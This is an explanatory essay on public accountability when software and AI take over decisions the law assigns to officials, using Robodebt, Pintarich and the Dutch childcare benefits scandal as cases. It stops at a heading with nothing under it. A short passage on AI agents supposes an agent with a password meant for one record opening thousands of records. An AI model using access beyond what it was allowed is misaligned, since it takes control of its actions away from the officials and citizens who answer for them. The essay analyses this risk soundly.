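# Accountability when AI systems take over decisions that the law assigns to officials

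## How governments hold officials to account, and how decisions move to machines

In a constitutional state, the law gives each public power to a particular office. A tax commissioner may waive interest on a late payment, and an official in a benefits agency may refuse a claim. Decision authority is the legal power to make such a decision. Officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse this authority, so governments also give superiors, courts, legislatures and voters ways to hold officials to account.

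Government agencies now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to prepare these decisions and sometimes to make them. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), reports that the US government's own inventory listed 3,611 AI uses across the executive branch as of 13 April 2026, and that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. The count covers uses of every kind, so it does not show how many decisions about individual people are now shaped by software. Accountability becomes difficult when a machine, or whoever runs it, effectively makes the choice while the law still names somebody else as the decision-maker.

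### Accountability as a relationship

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose an official refuses a claim for unemployment benefit because the claimant missed an interview. The official is the actor, though Bovens also allows the agency as a whole to be the actor. The official owes the claimant reasons and, if the claimant appeals, must justify the refusal to a tribunal, which is the forum. The tribunal can ask whether anyone sent notice of the interview, and to which address. If the notice went to a flat that the claimant had left months earlier, the tribunal can set the refusal aside. The agency then pays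 the arrears, and the official's superior may ask why nobody checked the address.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some would count reporting, justification and debate as enough. Bovens requires at least possible consequences, because without them an official merely supplies information. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a finding, but parliament can take it up with the minister, who can put pressure on the head of the agency. Transparency alone is not enough either, because an agency could publish every line of its software without any particular body having the job of questioning it. The disagreement matters more when machines make decisions, because a program that recorded grounds for each output might satisfy part of the looser definition but has no career, money or liberty to lose.

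An accountability gap exists where harm occurs and no forum can in practice make any person or body answer for it. (Philosophers also discuss a narrower "responsibility gap", the claim that no human can fairly take the blame for what a learning machine did.)

### Legal, hierarchical and democratic checks

Legal checks start from the rule that a public body needs a legal basis for its actions. An act without legal power is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") and therefore invalid. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) recounts how twentieth-century law in the Netherlands, Germany and France also regulated how officials use the powers they do have. Officials must prepare decisions carefully, justify them, treat like cases alike, and use each power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. Citizens can challenge decisions in an administrative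 court, and in the Netherlands they can do so without hiring a lawyer.

Officials may also face civil claims, disciplinary proceedings or prosecution. Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors can less often prosecute the institution itself. When Bovens wrote, Norway, Denmark and Ireland were the only European countries that accepted criminal liability for both central and local government.

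Inside an agency, the checks run along the chain of command, in which orders pass down the ranks and reports and responsibility pass back up. Bovens and Zouridis describe how unusual cases go to a more senior official, juniors need a superior's signature, and Dutch municipal welfare offices used to send decisions to a staff lawyer before issuing them. Superiors can back up these checks by reprimanding, moving or dismissing staff.

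Democratic accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegated power. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to representatives, who pass most of it to ministers, who pass much of it to civil servants. Civil servants therefore answer to ministers and ministers to parliament, a rule known as ministerial responsibility, and parliament answers to voters at elections. Auditors and ombudsmen supply much of the evidence used in these checks. British courts have relied on this chain to explain why officials may use ministers' powers. Lord Greene observed in the wartime *Carltona* case, in a passage which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams*, that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, so officials ordinarily exercise them under the minister's authority. He added that the law gives those functions to ministers because ministers are constitutionally responsible.

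All of these arrangements assume that a forum can identify the person under scrutiny, and that this person can give reasons and cares about the sanction. Identification is already hard in large organisations, where many people handle a policy and its originators may have left before anyone notices the fault. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation, its head or every member to account. Judging each individual by what he or she contributed is usually fairest, but it needs the best evidence. On sanctions, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that scientists run experiments carefully partly because the outcome can affect their own future. When an AI system fails, the response happens around the system, among the people who own or supervise it.

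Human officials have often escaped these checks too. Before computers arrived, Dutch officials who awarded student grants gave women less than men on the ground that women could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs through the 1980s, and that external accountability was largely absent. In national security, secrecy can prevent outsiders from learning even whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a US drone strike that killed civilians, and courts rarely hear such cases, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*.

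So a fair comparison sets automated decisions against officials as they actually behave, under supervision that is patchy and sometimes absent. It should also include what can be done after a failure. The department head who disliked student motorists was at least a known person who had formed a view, and a willing court or minister could have asked him to defend it.

### Lawful delegation and authority drift

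In a delegation, the holder of a decision-making power lawfully gives it to someone else, who stays answerable to the holder. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes a typical chain. A statute lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive interest on unpaid tax. One person can't handle all the requests, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in the Hobart office had authority to exercise it in the Deputy's name. Anyone who disputes a waiver decision can trace the authority from the officer back to the Commissioner.

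Legislatures can bring machines into such a chain. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefit decision to be made by an official or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". According to the official guide of Services Australia, the country's benefits agency, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 similarly allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

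The British wording ties the computer to a responsible person, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) treats such a tie as essential. It argues that a chain of authorisation has to end in a human decision-maker, and that having one AI system review another only makes the chain longer. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that automated welfare decisions without human oversight may be unlawful even where a statute permits them. They may amount to unlawful delegation, or to an unlawful "fettering" of discretion, which means applying a rule so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case. However, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on American administrative law to argue that legislators and judges who intervene too much in technical decisions lose the benefits of delegating them.

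Authority drift happens when the effective decision moves away from the person named in law without a lawful transfer. The legal texts stay the same, so the change is hard to see from them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a precedent from Tang China. After the An Lushan rebellion, the emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and their office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor's, although the emperor kept the right to decide throughout. Niu argues that software that retrieves records, ranks them and drafts recommendations now occupies a similar position, while an official still signs the final decision.

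The legal line between automating a decision and automating a step towards it can be fine, as British benefits administration shows. The Department for Work and Pensions maintains that it does not make automated decisions. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records the department's position that automation replaces "rules-based processing steps" and the decision remains the Secretary of State's. The report found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions, and that a lack of transparency made the errors hard to explain. If a processing step fixes the figure on which everything else depends, its legal classification matters little to the claimant.

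Nobody has a good measure of how common drift is. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that states with greater administrative capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu reads this as consistent with capable bureaucracies absorbing failures before the public hears of them. The same pattern would appear if capable states made fewer mistakes, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

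### How the effective decision moves

The most familiar route is routine approval, in which a decision-support system recommends or ranks options, a human formally decides, and the human gradually stops examining the recommendations. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. INSS, the strategic studies institute of the US National Defense University, describes how people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. This is a reasonable response to a good tool, but it is also why they miss its errors. Some reviewers never had a real chance to object. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* says a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

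*Pintarich* is an extreme case of official inattention, though it involved an ordinary computer template rather than AI. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest that he had asked the tax office to waive. A tax officer in Hobart keyed some details into the template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a sum described as including interest. The officer had not read the letter. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed from his bank and paid. The tax office later denied that it had ever decided to waive the interest, and two of the three appeal judges agreed, because nobody with authority had reached a conclusion on the request.

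Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the expectation that a human mental process precedes a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He argued that an agency should not be able to disown an apparent decision by pointing to what its officer had privately intended. The majority's approach keeps decisions in human hands as a matter of law, but it left the taxpayer to bear the cost of a letter the office had sent without reading. Kerr's approach would have held the agency to what its system sent out.

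In other agencies, the people who turn the rules into software make the choice long before any case arises. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy", in which system analysts and software designers hold the discretion that caseworkers used to have. By 2014 computers were settling 77% of Dutch applications for child benefit (a payment to parents) and handling about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in both systems "virtually untraceable" because the programs had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the rules from the rest of the process.

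But the same researchers also credit automation with faster and more equal treatment, and with removing individual caseworkers' prejudices from the allocation of benefits. This would have helped the women who were supposedly able to sew. However, a prejudice or misreading of the law that is written into the code affects every applicant the rule covers. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes when designers have already fixed the objectives and trade-offs. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, add that when a company supplies the system, policy choices can end up being made in procurement contracts, without public input. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) conclude that the hierarchical, judicial and political controls of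 the caseworker era are no longer enough for such agencies.

Officials can also start using a tool for decisions it was never approved to make. Suppose an agency buys a program to sort claims so that inspectors know where to start, and a busy office begins refusing the claims at the bottom of the list unread. The original legal review considered only sorting, and nobody has authorised using the program to refuse claims. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that agencies should decide in advance who may halt a system when this happens. He also wants them to record who approved it, within what limits, and who chose to keep relying on it. Sidney is offering advice and does not measure how often such misuse happens. Without those records, though, a court or auditor would struggle to establish when the use changed,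 let alone who was responsible.

Sometimes the people operating the tool have no authority over the decision. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines has a small group of software developers who work in a separate building and are free to devise new applications. They have no formal power to decide, yet Zouridis and colleagues found that they steer much of the development in practice. Their proposals take effect only if management adopts them, so the lawful decision-maker can still refuse. The decision-maker loses that control in practice when approval becomes a formality, or when outsiders use a tool to produce decisions that the competent office merely issues under its name. The legal question, with or without a computer, is whether the person who holds the power actually exercised it.

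With AI agents, the effective choice may belong to no person. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites, with little supervision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) explains that a person can read each answer from a chatbot before acting on it, whereas an agent may take many steps across several systems without review, so somebody has to answer for a whole course of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an agent's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that written limits work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. An official who gives an agent a password to fetch one record may have given it the means to open thousands. If the agent opens them, the official can truthfully tell an inquiry that nobody asked it to, and the inquiry will have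 to ask who issued the password and who should have restricted it.

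## Robodebt: unlawful welfare debts raised by an automated calculation in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that used a program to estimate people's income in each fortnight by dividing their yearly earnings by 26. The government demanded money back from people on benefits who had reported less than the estimate. The scheme had no proper legal basis. It involved no artificial intelligence, but it is useful for studying accountability because many bodies later examined it and published their findings, down to individual emails and meetings.

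*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

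### Income averaging

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report that figure themselves. The tax office held annual totals. Robodebt spread each person's annual total evenly across the year, compared the result with each fortnightly report, and treated any excess as undeclared income, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved.

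A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income during that time. The program divides her total earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. It therefore counts A$13,000 as undeclared income during her time on benefits. Her supposed debt is the amount by which that income would have reduced her benefits. If an income of A$1,000 reduced the fortnightly payment by A$400, for instance, she would be told to repay A$5,200 that she did not owe.

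The calculation is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits do not, because their work is casual, part-time or intermittent. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in 2021 that this should have been obvious to the responsible ministers and senior officials.

### Who could raise a debt, and what the program replaced

Social security law gave the relevant powers to the Secretary of the responsible department, who could delegate them to officials. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled policy and legislation, while the Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, paid benefits and recovered overpayments. Neither department could create a debt simply by asserting one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded that averaging did not follow the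 Social Security Act's required method for calculating income.

Staff used averaging before Robodebt, but only in exceptional cases, when a full manual investigation had not produced enough information, according to what Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of payment integrity, told the anti-corruption investigators. The new scheme applied it automatically when a recipient did not respond. Officials projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion, and those savings depended on staff not doing the manual investigations. Withnell agreed under questioning that the costings assumed automatic averaging, and that administrative costs would rise if the department relied less on the online process.

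The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, asking them to show that they had not under-reported their income and demanding repayment if they did not. Because the scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, a recipient might need payslips from a casual job that had ended five or six years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. DHS was supposed to mark the files of vulnerable recipients so that they could be excluded or helped, but it used the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed.

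Robodebt was a clear case of authority drift. The law still assigned the decision on each debt to the Secretary or a delegate, but when a recipient never answered the letter, a default setting in the program determined the outcome.

### What happened to the legal advice

DSS had legal advice in 2014 that using averaged income to calculate entitlements might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found that a brief of 12 February 2015 to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, noted that the plan required a change in the law. Morrison authorised DHS to develop the proposal further in consultation with DSS.

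Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, then told Malisa Golightly of DHS that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. When the two departments met on 27 February, Withnell told DSS officials that the revised plan would not use averaging, and he reworded the proposal to match. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew throughout that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme. On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal, one of 51 in the social services budget submission. The document disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty.

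A second opportunity came in January 2017, after press criticism had led DHS to pause the scheme. The department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, told colleagues that she did not believe it had legal advice covering the whole process. She set out questions that a review could answer, but nobody commissioned one. The investigators thought this was most likely because Golightly had decided not to "scare the horses" by seeking outside advice. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not give her own account.

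Lawyers Weekly's *Officials behind failed robodebt scheme escape investigation by corruption body* reports the finding that in-house legal teams took a "remarkably passive approach" to giving advice, and that lawyers in the two departments failed to share advice with each other.

### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the department's first response. In the second, she said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, that DHS had since adjusted its use of averaging, and that DSS therefore no longer believed legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she knew each of these statements was misleading.

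In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative requirements, and DHS resumed it. The Ombudsman had rightly asked whether the scheme complied with the law, but by accepting the answer, the office gave the scheme an official clearance it had not had before.

Recipients could also challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members rejected averaging in numerous first-tier decisions, including one by the law professor Terry Carney in March 2017. Recipients who won had their debts set aside or recalculated, but the program kept raising the same kind of debt against others. The department did not take the legal question to a higher body by appealing, and the tribunal did not routinely publish first-tier rulings, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument against averaging had succeeded. The Royal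 Commission later recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

### The courts and compensation

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court declared a demand against one recipient, Deanna Amato, invalid because a decision-maker could not be satisfied from averaged tax data that she owed anything. The government had conceded the point, so no minister or official had to defend the scheme at a contested trial.

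A class action followed, and the parties settled it in 2020. The government reduced to zero all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, promised to refund what it had collected, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the affair "a massive failure of public administration". He also said the materials before him contained little to prove that ministers or senior officials had actually known that the scheme was unlawful.

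The claimants went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence they had previously lacked. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. No individual official contributed to any of the compensation. It all came from public funds, as it usually does when a court or a settlement holds an agency liable as a whole.

### Findings against individuals

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, puts its budget at about A$30 million. Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. In a sealed chapter she referred individuals to several bodies, including the federal police, the public service regulator and the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

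The regulator, the Australian Public Service Commission, announced in September 2024 that it had found 97 breaches of the public service code of conduct by 12 current and former officials. It named two of them, both former heads of DHS: Kathryn Campbell, who led the department when the scheme began, and Renée Leon, who succeeded her and questioned the scheme's lawfulness in 2018. Officials still in the service received penalties ranging from a reprimand to a demotion, but those who had left could not be disciplined. The Royal Commission had already recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials and making it clear that the regulator could investigate former agency heads.

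In April 2024 a deputy commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided to take no action on the six people referred to it. After complaints, the Commission's Inspector investigated and found that the Commissioner, Paul Brereton, had mismanaged a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six. The Inspector classed this as "officer misconduct" resulting from a mistake of law or fact. An independent reviewer, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that they warranted investigation. Another deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation without Brereton's involvement. She heard 39 witnesses in private, and the Commission published her report on 11 March 2026.

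Kilgour found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015 and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. She found that the other four, Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and the DSS official Catherine Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Withnell's lawyers argued that he had acted on Golightly's instructions. Kilgour thought it more likely that he had devised the misleading wording himself, and added that a superior's order would not have excused him.

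She did not refer either official for prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission can also compel people to answer questions, which helped the public learn what had happened, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. The Commission explained that Withnell's and Wilson's admissions in its hearings were an important part of the evidence, and that reasonable doubt would remain without them. Both had already retired from the public service, and the questioning led to no punishment.

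Campbell's case shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the standard a forum applies. The code of conduct covers care and diligence as well as honesty, so an official can breach it without being corrupt. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell instructed staff to stop work on a request for outside legal advice, and that she told the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers not to deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme's failings. Kilgour found insufficient evidence of the first instruction. On the second, she concluded that the department probably feared leaks and freedom-of-information requests, since the minister had already received the substance of the report in a confidential presentation. Hiding a report from the public is a serious matter for accountability, even if the minister knew its contents and the conduct was not corrupt.

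Morrison's case is the hardest for the theory of ministerial responsibility. The Royal Commission had found that he understood the proposal involved averaging, had been warned that this conflicted with the legislative scheme, and did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared the necessary legal changes. Kilgour accepted his evidence that he had relied on his department and on the Finance department's briefing. The Expenditure Review Committee was sitting for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and she did not think a minister could be expected to re-examine whether each proposal needed legislation.

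Her reasoning is realistic about how a cabinet works. It also means that a minister can be responsible to parliament for a submission without being personally at fault for its contents. The officials who supplied the contents can be careless without being corrupt, and the two inquiries differed largely in what they were willing to infer about what people knew. Canberra Daily reported that all the investigations requested in the sealed chapter were complete once the findings were published. The disciplinary measures of 2024 remain the main formal penalties that any individual has faced.

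### Whether a computer's output is a decision

Australian law has two answers to the question of what counts as a decision. The first comes from *Pintarich*, a 2018 case in which a taxpayer relied on a letter that the tax officer had not read. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express that conclusion outwardly, and that the letter met only the second requirement.

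If a court applied this test to a Robodebt demand that no official had considered, it might hold that nobody had made a decision. That could help the recipient, who, unlike Joseph Pintarich, would want the agency's letter to have no legal effect. But rights of appeal commonly apply to "decisions", so the same finding might leave a tribunal with nothing to review.

Parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and deems those decisions to be the Secretary's own. A recipient can then appeal as if the Secretary had decided personally, and the department cannot avoid the appeal by arguing that nobody considered the case.

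The deeming provision determines whose decision it is, but not whether the decision is lawful. A Secretary who personally divided Amato's yearly income by 26 would have had no better grounds for demanding money from her. The provision also attributes any number of outputs to one person without requiring anyone to look at any of them. A court can name that person in its order, but whether the person knows what the program is doing depends on other rules, which Australia has been slower to write.

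### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they automate decisions, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed that a new or existing body monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability.

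Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek write in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all of the Royal Commission's recommendations. On automation, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government originally undertook only to "consider" a legal framework and an audit agency, so it could keep that commitment without creating either.

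Reforms to the conduct of officials have gone further. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. The budget recommendations call for new proposals to state whether they need legislative change, and for departments to attach any legal advice on this. If officials had followed such rules honestly in 2015, the Cabinet committee would probably have seen the warning. The rules are less effective for programs that depart from their approved design after launch or never go through the budget process.

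The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* set out the Royal Commission's automation proposals for public consultation, which closed in January 2025. According to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report from Vietnam's state news agency, Tin Tức TTXVN, the department was still working on the framework in late 2026 and had given no date for a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. The bill, which the House of Representatives was still considering, would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to request review. The government's planned AI safety law is a separate proposal.

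For now, people often cannot find out whether a program decided their case. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an October 2025 review by the Information Commissioner's office of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Four disclosed on their websites that they did so, nine mentioned automated decision-making without confirming whether they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of these agencies may not use their powers. Because the review relied on public material, it measures disclosure rather than how common automation is.

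A current dispute over home care for older people suggests that the delay has caused practical problems. Assessors enter information about a person's needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which produces a recommended funding level. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian, the assessors cannot change the result even when they consider it clinically wrong. The Ombudsman called the tool unreasonable and unfair, and found that the responsible agency had not implemented the Robodebt recommendations on transparency. Since July, assessors have been able to refer errors to the health department. The Ombudsman doubts that this is enough and wants parliament to let assessors correct the result themselves.

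## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the resignation of a cabinet

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It demanded sums that many could not repay, and some lost their jobs or homes. Heikkila, a journalist who covered the affair for Politico, interviewed a mother named Leysner whose case lasted nine years. She suffered depression and burnout, and at times her son went to school with a hole in his shoe.

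The entire Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal on 15 January 2021, whereas Robodebt led to disciplinary measures against a few officials. The Dutch case is therefore a good test of what democratic accountability can do when software has helped choose whom to target.

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the account after the year ends, which gets money quickly to parents but also to fraudsters. In one notorious case, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax authority's benefits service, Toeslagen, had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case led it to do so even more.

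### How the risk model chose whom to check

From 2013 Toeslagen used a program called the risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The most detailed account is a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the program used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1. An application scored high if it resembled past incorrect ones on several indicators.

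Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Officials checked the 100 with the highest scores, although Toeslagen also said that they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then added the next highest. They could hold back payment and ask the parents for documents. The program did not show officials which indicators had raised the score, so they could not have told a parent or a court why they were checking that family. Amnesty International says that parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer.

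One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being a non-citizen raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The surviving scorecards and training records show that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not consider. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the indicator separated people by whether they held Dutch nationality.

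Toeslagen removed the nationality indicator for a statistical rather than a legal reason, because it no longer improved the model's predictions. By then the data protection authority had asked about it. In July 2017 the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen conceded in April 2019 that this reply had been inaccurate or incomplete. Officials in Australia similarly gave the Ombudsman a misleading answer in 2017 when it asked the right question about Robodebt.

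### How small errors became large debts

A high score led only to a check. The recovery rule, which applied if the check found a fault, ruined families. Until October 2019, parents who could not document all their childcare, or had not paid their full share of the cost, could lose the benefit for the whole year. A missing timesheet or receipt could be enough, even if the childminder was to blame and the tax authority had paid the money directly to the childminding agency.

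A family with childcare costs of €12,000 and a 96% benefit, for example, would receive €11,520 in advance and owe the remaining €480. If the parents paid only €400, they would be €80 short, but the tax authority could reclaim all €11,520. Poorer families received a larger share of their costs in advance, so they had more to repay.

Officials made repayment harder still. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without examining what the parent had done. The parent then lost the right to pay in instalments. Amnesty International recounts that the tax authority adopted the threshold solely to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. Officials were using the size of the debt in place of a judgement about the parent's state of mind, and no self-learning algorithm was involved.

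For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, read the legislation as requiring full repayment and overturned lower courts that disagreed. On 23 October 2019 it reversed itself in two judgments, holding that the tax authority had to weigh the parents' interests and keep its demands proportionate. The public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) recounts this history in *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021), its decision on a criminal complaint about the affair.

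### How much of the harm came from the model

The model probably did not select most of the families who came forward as victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 8,400 cases between 2013 and 2019, though the real number of checks may have been higher because of the 0.8 rule. By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward.

Many parents came to officials' attention through an anti-fraud team called CAF. When the team suspected a childminding agency, officials stopped payments to all the parents who used it, before looking at any of them individually. The best-known case, CAF 11, involved 309 parents. Officials knew by 2013 or 2014 that the method would hurt honest people. They assumed that it was justified in 80% of cases and that the other 20%, whom they called "the good ones", would suffer. Staff also ran their own searches by nationality. An alert about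 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Ordinary administrative software did harm too. The law allowed officials to suspend payments during an investigation, but their computer system had no option to do so, so they cut the benefit to zero for the rest of the year. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that this did not comply with the legislation. This was a mundane form of authority drift, because the system's design had removed a choice that parliament had given to officials.

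Without the model, some families would have escaped a check, and non-citizen parents would have faced one less source of discrimination. The recovery rule would still have ruined other families over small mistakes, but the model helped determine which families faced that risk and raised it for non-citizens.

### Parliament, the resignation and the election

In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. Little changed until the case was taken up by journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and by the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. They spent years extracting documents and answers from the finance ministry. Menno Snel, the state secretary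 (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019.

In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee to investigate. Its report of 17 December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, for the legislation, and the administrative courts, for how they had applied it. Within a week the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused. The cabinet resigned four weeks after the report.

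Most ministers lost very little by resigning. An election was already due in March 2021, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker government. Eric Wiebes, a minister who had earlier been responsible for the tax authority, left at once. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as leader of the opposition Labour Party. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stood again, and his party came first with 34 seats, one more than before. The four governing parties together gained two seats. In January 2022 they formed another cabinet under Rutte, and Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister at the time of the resignation, became foreign minister.

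Voters were also choosing who should manage the pandemic, and each had a single vote to cover every issue, so the result does not show that they thought the scandal unimportant. For the same reason, an election is a poor way to judge how an agency has used a risk model, particularly when one of the parties to blame is in opposition.

Parliament later held a full inquiry into anti-fraud policy, with witnesses under oath. The inquiry committee reported in February 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that the same could happen again.

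### Fines and criminal complaints

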